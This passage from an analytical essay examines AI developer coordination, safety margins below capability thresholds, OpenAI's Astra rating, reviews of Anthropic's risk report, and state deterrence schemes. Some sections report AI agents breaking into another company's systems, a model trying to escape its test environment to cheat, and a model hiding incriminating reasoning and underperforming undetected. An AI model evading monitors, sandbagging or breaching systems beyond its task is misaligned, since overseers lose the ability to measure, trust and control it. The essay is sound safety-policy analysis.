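The developers may not agree that the cliff exists. If one of them thinks there is only a 50% chance that it does, its expected loss falls from 5 to 2.5. With the cliff at a known 8, that is still far more than the 0.8 it would save. With the cliff somewhere between 6 and 10, each unit is worth 2.5/4, or about 0.63, so this developer won't hold back. It would do so only if it were more than 80% sure that the cliff exists. The students in the experiments all had the same information about the odds, but an agreement between AI developers could fail because of the one that doubts the danger most.

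Developers' beliefs about where the threshold lies also change as AI improves. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between capability levels 0 and 10, and developers advance from 0 until something goes wrong, each level they pass safely narrows the remaining range. At level c, the range is 10 − c wide, so the risk of crossing the threshold is 1/(10 − c) per unit of further capability. If crossing it causes a loss of 5 and holding back gives up a benefit of 1 per unit, holding back becomes worthwhile once c is above 5. There is a 50% chance that developers will have crossed the threshold before reaching that level.

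Under other beliefs about where the threshold lies, the incentive to stop weakens after each safe step. Suppose each doubling of capability carries a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. The risk per unit of capability is then 10% going from level 1 to 2, about 5% from 2 to 4, and about 2.5% from 4 to 8. Developers could also wrongly conclude from a quiet period that they haven't crossed the threshold, since some harms take time to appear and a misaligned system might wait for a better opportunity.

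### Penalties at an agreed point

Barrett jokingly suggests that countries could solve the problem by building a doomsday machine that sets off a catastrophe at a specified level of greenhouse gases. This would replace an uncertain threshold with a known one. A less drastic way to do this is for the parties to choose a threshold themselves and penalize crossing it.

The penalty can be quite small. In the gradual version of the ten-developer example, a developer that abandons its unit of restraint saves 1 and loses 0.3, so any certain penalty above 0.7 removes the temptation. In the version where the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 10, the gain is 0.5, so a penalty just above 0.5 is enough. The prospect of losing 5 in a catastrophe was a weak deterrent because one developer's decision changed the probability of catastrophe by only 0.1. A penalty falls entirely on the developer that exceeds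 the agreed limit, and the developer knows that limit in advance. If the others would detect only half of all violations, the penalties have to be twice as large.

Trade restrictions have worked this way. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restrict trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains by staying out, it will want to join as long as enough others do.

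Developers could also penalize cheating by ending the agreement. Suppose the gradual game repeats every month, and each developer earns 2 a month while all ten hold back. A developer that cheats earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 a month until the others notice and stop cooperating, after which everyone earns nothing. Cheating is worthwhile only if the developer values income at the time of discovery at less than about 26% of the same income today. A developer that values income a year from now at half as much as income today would therefore still comply if the others needed a year to catch it. But the threat does not deter a developer that expects to win a permanent lead before it is caught, and the others might prefer to negotiate a new deal rather than carry out a punishment that also hurts them.

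### Focal points

A penalty has to apply past some line, and on a smooth risk curve no point is naturally a better place for that line than the points beside it. The parties can still settle on a point if it stands out. The economist Schelling (1980) called this a focal point, one that each party expects the others to expect. He asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner they couldn't talk to, and they would get nothing if the two claims totaled more than $100. Of the 40, 36 claimed $50. In the poker-chip experiment with a known threshold, 56% of students bought exactly 15 chips, an equal share of 150.

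A focal point can be arbitrary. In another of Schelling's problems, the owner of a lost $16 offered the finder a $2 reward, and the finder demanded half. They then had to settle on a figure without talking further, or lose all the money. A mediator suggested $5 to each of them separately and told each that the other would hear the same suggestion. All 15 people who answered, eight owners and seven finders, chose $5. The mediator had no power over them and the figure had no special merit, but after they had rejected each other's proposals, each could expect the other to choose it.

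Simple lines work better than finely adjusted ones. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that someone who demands 52.3% of a pie has to explain why it shouldn't be 51% or 55%. In a passage in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling says that "no gas" was an unambiguous rule in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

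Nuclear weapons are the best example of a sharp line across a gradual scale. *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling, 2005), a Nobel lecture, notes that by about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional ones, so explosive power did not separate the two. Countries still treated every nuclear weapon as different in kind, partly because they feared that once anyone used a small one, there would be no obvious place to stop. In 1964 President Johnson said, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." By then the tradition of not using nuclear weapons had lasted 19 years, and that tradition was most of what a country stood to lose by using a small one.

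An AI agreement could work in the same way even if risk rises gradually. A model slightly past the limit might be hardly more dangerous than one just below it, but releasing it would trigger the penalty and show the other parties that the limit no longer held. Each party would have to weigh a small gain in capability against losing the whole agreement, which gives it a much stronger reason to stop than the small increase in danger does.

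Such a line is easier to weaken than a real cliff, because someone who wants to cross it can truthfully say that one small step does little harm. Schelling writes that John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state in the 1950s, considered the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons false and wanted to break it down. He warns that someone like Dulles may try to weaken a barrier when it hardly matters, so that it is out of the way when it does. The nuclear line survived Dulles, but Schelling was not sure how much of that was achievement and how much was luck.

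## Setting an agreed limit before the danger threshold

An agreement to stop at a set limit is useful only if the parties can tell that they are nearing the limit and stop in time. Rising risk is their reason to stop, but how much warning they get depends on how capability grows. The less warning they get, the further below the danger threshold they have to set the limit.

### The size of the margin

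Suppose the parties test the leading models at regular intervals. In the worst case, a model passes the limit just after a test, and nobody finds out until the next one. Testers then need time to analyse the results, the parties to confer, and developers to stop. Capability keeps growing throughout, so if T months pass between a model passing the limit and developers stopping, the margin between the limit and the danger threshold has to cover T months of progress.

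It also has to cover two kinds of surprise. The tests may understate what a model can do by the equivalent of E months of progress, and a new model may arrive J months ahead of the trend. In months of progress, the margin is therefore

M = T + E + J.

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found in METR's time horizons equals roughly 5.6 months of progress. Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months is a rough estimate of the largest jump.

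For T, suppose that a single laboratory tests every month and needs another month to analyse the results and stop. A group of governments might test every two months, wait four months for an outside review, and need three more to confer and act. (The review of Anthropic's automated research by METR took nearly that long to appear.)

| | One laboratory | Several governments |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during one cycle | 2 months | 9 months |
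| Measurement error | 5.6 months | 5.6 months |
| Largest plausible jump | 7 months | 7 months |
| Margin | 14.6 months | 21.6 months |
| The same margin in doublings | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Agreed limit, if danger begins at 100-hour tasks | about 12 hours | about 4 hours |

The 100-hour threshold is invented, and the other figures come from different tests, so the results are rough. But they show how early a limit may have to apply. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's software tasks had already passed four hours in November 2025.

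Adding the three terms assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If the measurement error and the jump are independent, a common rule is to combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which reduces the governments' margin to 18 months and raises their limit to about seven hours. But Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview's lead went up to 13 months, and using that figure in the simple sum gives a margin of nearly 28 months and a limit below two hours.

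Measurements also tend to underestimate what a model can do. Better tools and prompting can improve a model's performance after it has been tested, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any single round of tests as a lower bound. METR's horizons may be too low for another reason. When ErnestScribbler counted people's failed attempts at the tasks as well as their successes, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, or about two months of progress.

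Faster progress requires a larger margin on the capability scale, because capability grows more during each cycle. If the doubling time halved to 2.35 months, and the error and the jump stayed the same size in doublings, the governments' margin would grow from 4.6 doublings to 6.5 and their limit would drop to about one hour. A shorter cycle allows a smaller margin. At the original pace, cutting the cycle from nine months to three would let the governments raise their limit from four hours to ten. Developers that want to build more capable models therefore have a reason to accept quick inspections.

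All this assumes that the danger threshold is known. If the parties think it could be anywhere from 50 to 200 hours, the cautious choice is to measure the margin from 50, which means giving up another doubling. They may struggle to agree on that, because an uncertain threshold also weakens each party's own incentive to hold back.

### Passing the limit between releases

A model can pass the limit unnoticed even if capability follows the trend exactly. Suppose the limit is 16 hours, the danger threshold is 32, and a developer's current model is at 12. If the developer releases its next model eight months later, at 4.7 months per doubling, that model will be at 39 hours, past both the limit and the danger threshold. If the developer tests only finished models, nobody will have tested a model between 12 and 39 hours.

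Testing unfinished versions during training would help. If the model in training improved in line with the trend, then after two months, monthly tests would measure it at about 16 hours, with the danger threshold still nearly five months away. But a single training run may not follow the long-term trend, and a developer may add a lot of capability in a few weeks.

Without such tests, the developer has to compare the limit with the model it is about to build rather than the one it has. If the limit were 16 hours and models came eight months apart, it would have to stop once its current model reached about five hours.

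### Limits on capability and limits on risk

The parties could instead limit risk itself, as regulators do in other industries. Under US aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare such limits with capability limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They consider risk limits more principled, because harm is what people want to prevent. A risk limit can also cover hacking and biological weapons consistently, and makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable.

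Nobody can estimate AI risks reliably, and a company that has to stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the two kinds of limit together. People first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how AI could lead to the harm and find the capability at which the risk would become too high. That capability triggers the safeguards. In the notation used earlier, they solve g(c) = R\* for c, where R\* is the acceptable risk, and then subtract the margin.

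A steep risk curve g makes it easier for people who disagree about acceptable risk to agree on a capability limit. Suppose one party would accept 10% of the final level of risk and another only 1%. If g is an S-curve that climbs from 10% to 90% over two doublings of capability, their preferred limits are just over one doubling apart, or about five months of progress. If the climb takes ten doublings, their limits are 5.5 doublings apart, which is more than two years.

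It also makes a limit on risk harder to check. Near the bottom of the steep curve, mismeasuring a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 changes its estimated risk by a factor of about 14. On the gradual curve, the same error changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

Developers who follow the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act are expected to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on which methods qualify. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace rely on engineers being able to list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI.

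A weakness of capability limits is that they stay fixed when access or defences change. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit may be too strict if it ignores barriers that would stop the harm. A limit can also become too loose, for instance when a model that anyone can download gains the abilities of a restricted one.

### What experts think of thresholds

Experts share many of these doubts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 379 specialists in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In total, 166 specialists took part, though not all answered every question.

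| Statement, in shortened form | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within limits | 1.44 |
| Reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| A company past a capability threshold should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| If it can't add adequate ones, it should pause | 0.83 |
| A company past a "red line" should pause | 1.27 |
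| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

A red line in this survey was a capability that no safeguard could make acceptable. Respondents were more willing to see a company pause at a red line than at an ordinary capability threshold. Their average response was exactly zero on whether passing a risk limit should automatically rule out a release.

Support was weakest for testing before training, which would leave the most time to respond. Average support was 1.46 for tests before release, 0.83 during training and 0.46 before training. Tests before release would not have caught the 39-hour model in the example until it existed.

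Private-sector respondents also agreed less that developers should base capability limits on risk, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The survey is now two years old, so opinions may have changed.

Most company policies include little like a calculated safety margin. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds should include one because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They scored twelve company policies against standards from industries such as aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and no company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies say that a company "may consider" pausing, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has broken a commitment.

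### OpenAI's Astra

The clearest test of a capability limit so far came in August 2026. OpenAI's framework rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first, given earlier, is that the model can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It had not yet specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

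On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It also voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

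On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. This was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

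The capability limit was only part of the reason for the two-week pause. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, links the pause to that incident. So a real accident may have slowed development as much as the rating did.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed four days later that Astra was Critical. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later.

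In practice, the limit required OpenAI to add safeguards but did not stop capability from growing. By acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for proof, the company allowed for measurement error in its decision. But there was no model between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower.

### What the rating measured and what the safeguards changed

All the evidence for the rating concerned Astra's abilities. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In a newer test on 20 serious flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a file.

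The safeguards were meant to reduce risk while leaving that ability in place. OpenAI tested whether people could trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking. Sol refused 59% of these requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Suppose that, when it complies, Sol succeeds at some kind of attack 10% of the time and Astra succeeds 50% of the time. About 4% of requests would then lead to a working attack with either model, despite the fivefold gain in ability.

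That offset works only for attacks that Sol could already carry out. Where Sol always failed and Astra always succeeds, as on AISI's hardest simulated network, the risk rises from zero however good the refusals are. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be an 83% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. OpenAI has other defences, such as monitoring accounts and restricting advanced access, which should stop some attackers before they can try that many times.

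A separate set of safeguards concerns what the model does on its own. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could avoid detection when testers pushed it to underperform deliberately in evaluations.

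If later models did this without being told to, tests would understate their abilities by an unknown amount, so no fixed allowance for measurement error would be safe. OpenAI's framework recommends using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability in such cases. The findings so far come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring.

The harder problem for an agreement among several developers is who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It could do so only if the overall risk did not meaningfully rise, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Even so, Stelling and colleagues warn that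 standards could fall across the industry if companies measure their own risk against one another's.

### Safety that depends on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models to be low. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

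In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

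The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

An argument from limited ability gets weaker as ability grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 0.1% chance that it would be capable of succeeding, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 1 in 20,000. If the model's chance of being capable rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 40. To keep it at the old level, the other two factors together would have to fall 500-fold. (The numbers are invented.)

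A finding of low risk therefore needs an expiry date. The METR researchers published their finding about three months after the July date it applied to. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own argument, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Better evidence about alignment would make safety less dependent on models' limited ability, but such evidence is scarce. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to pass it during training. Cotra supports having outsiders verify companies' promises to slow down, but worries that people plan to audit safety claims that nobody has yet made precise.

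### Deterrence between states

A company can stop its own training run, but governments that distrust one another need some other way to enforce a limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes one called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using methods from covert interference to attacks on data centres. Each state would expect this and so would have less reason to try.

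*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that gradual progress gives rival states no clear moment to act. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as the trigger, with thousands of AI systems developing their successors. MIRI expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly up to that point, which invites "salami slicing", where a state advances in steps too small to justify a response.

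If AI speeds up a country's research by another 5% every month, no single month's increase looks like a provocation, but the speed-up doubles in a little over 14 months. If rivals can estimate the speed-up only to within a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the country can exceed an agreed limit for 17 months before they can be sure it has done so.

MIRI also considers fully automated research much too late a trigger, because little time might remain between that point and a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly rivals can respond. If they need two months to detect automated research, two to decide and one to carry out the sabotage, they would finish a month early if superintelligence took six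 months to arrive, but too late if it took four. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the trigger might prove too close to superintelligence, and suggest that states could then use inspections to enforce earlier limits with wider margins.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Law often relies on vague terms such as "reasonable" too. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a slightly better model is not visible to everyone in the way an attack on a power grid is, and no court could settle the meaning of a vague limit for the United States and China. Vagueness could also lead a nervous state to strike early.

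AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing what a rival is doing is harder than the proposal assumes. Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on ordinary espionage at first and to adopt inspections as they come to prefer them to an all-out race. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal.

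MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. But a six-month delay gives the other parties six more months to respond, and Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold off a dangerous project only for some years, until states have something more stable.

MIRI instead proposes setting an earlier limit on things that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. This would give more warning but delay some benefits of AI. The limit would also need regular revision. If software became twice as efficient each year, a limit on computing power would have to halve each year to keep capability at the same level.

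### International red lines

In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines for AI. Under the proposal, no AI system should seek undue power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should any system be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about these dangers.

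Most of these lines concern what a system can do, but the one on power concerns what it does, and the one on weapons concerns uplift, so the three kinds of line need different tests. Whether a model has crossed the line on cyberattacks can also depend on whether safeguards count. Judged by ability alone, a model that meets OpenAI's Critical definition seems to be at or past that line. OpenAI responded with safeguards and released the model, whereas a red line in the survey's sense would have required a pause.

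Governments have endorsed the idea of agreed limits but have not set specific ones. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU declared that they would identify thresholds for severe risk, and 16 developers promised to set their own. Jackson and colleagues, writing in September 2026, trace red lines to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, but still describe their use for AI as an emerging area.

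Existing legal duties rely heavily on the companies' own policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and Stelling and colleagues find many of the companies' promises vague. The fine is also probably smaller than what a developer could gain by passing its limit.

By autumn 2026, the more urgent debate was about the speed of AI development. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some training after a series of misalignment incidents, and that some researchers and industry leaders wanted the whole field to slow down soon.
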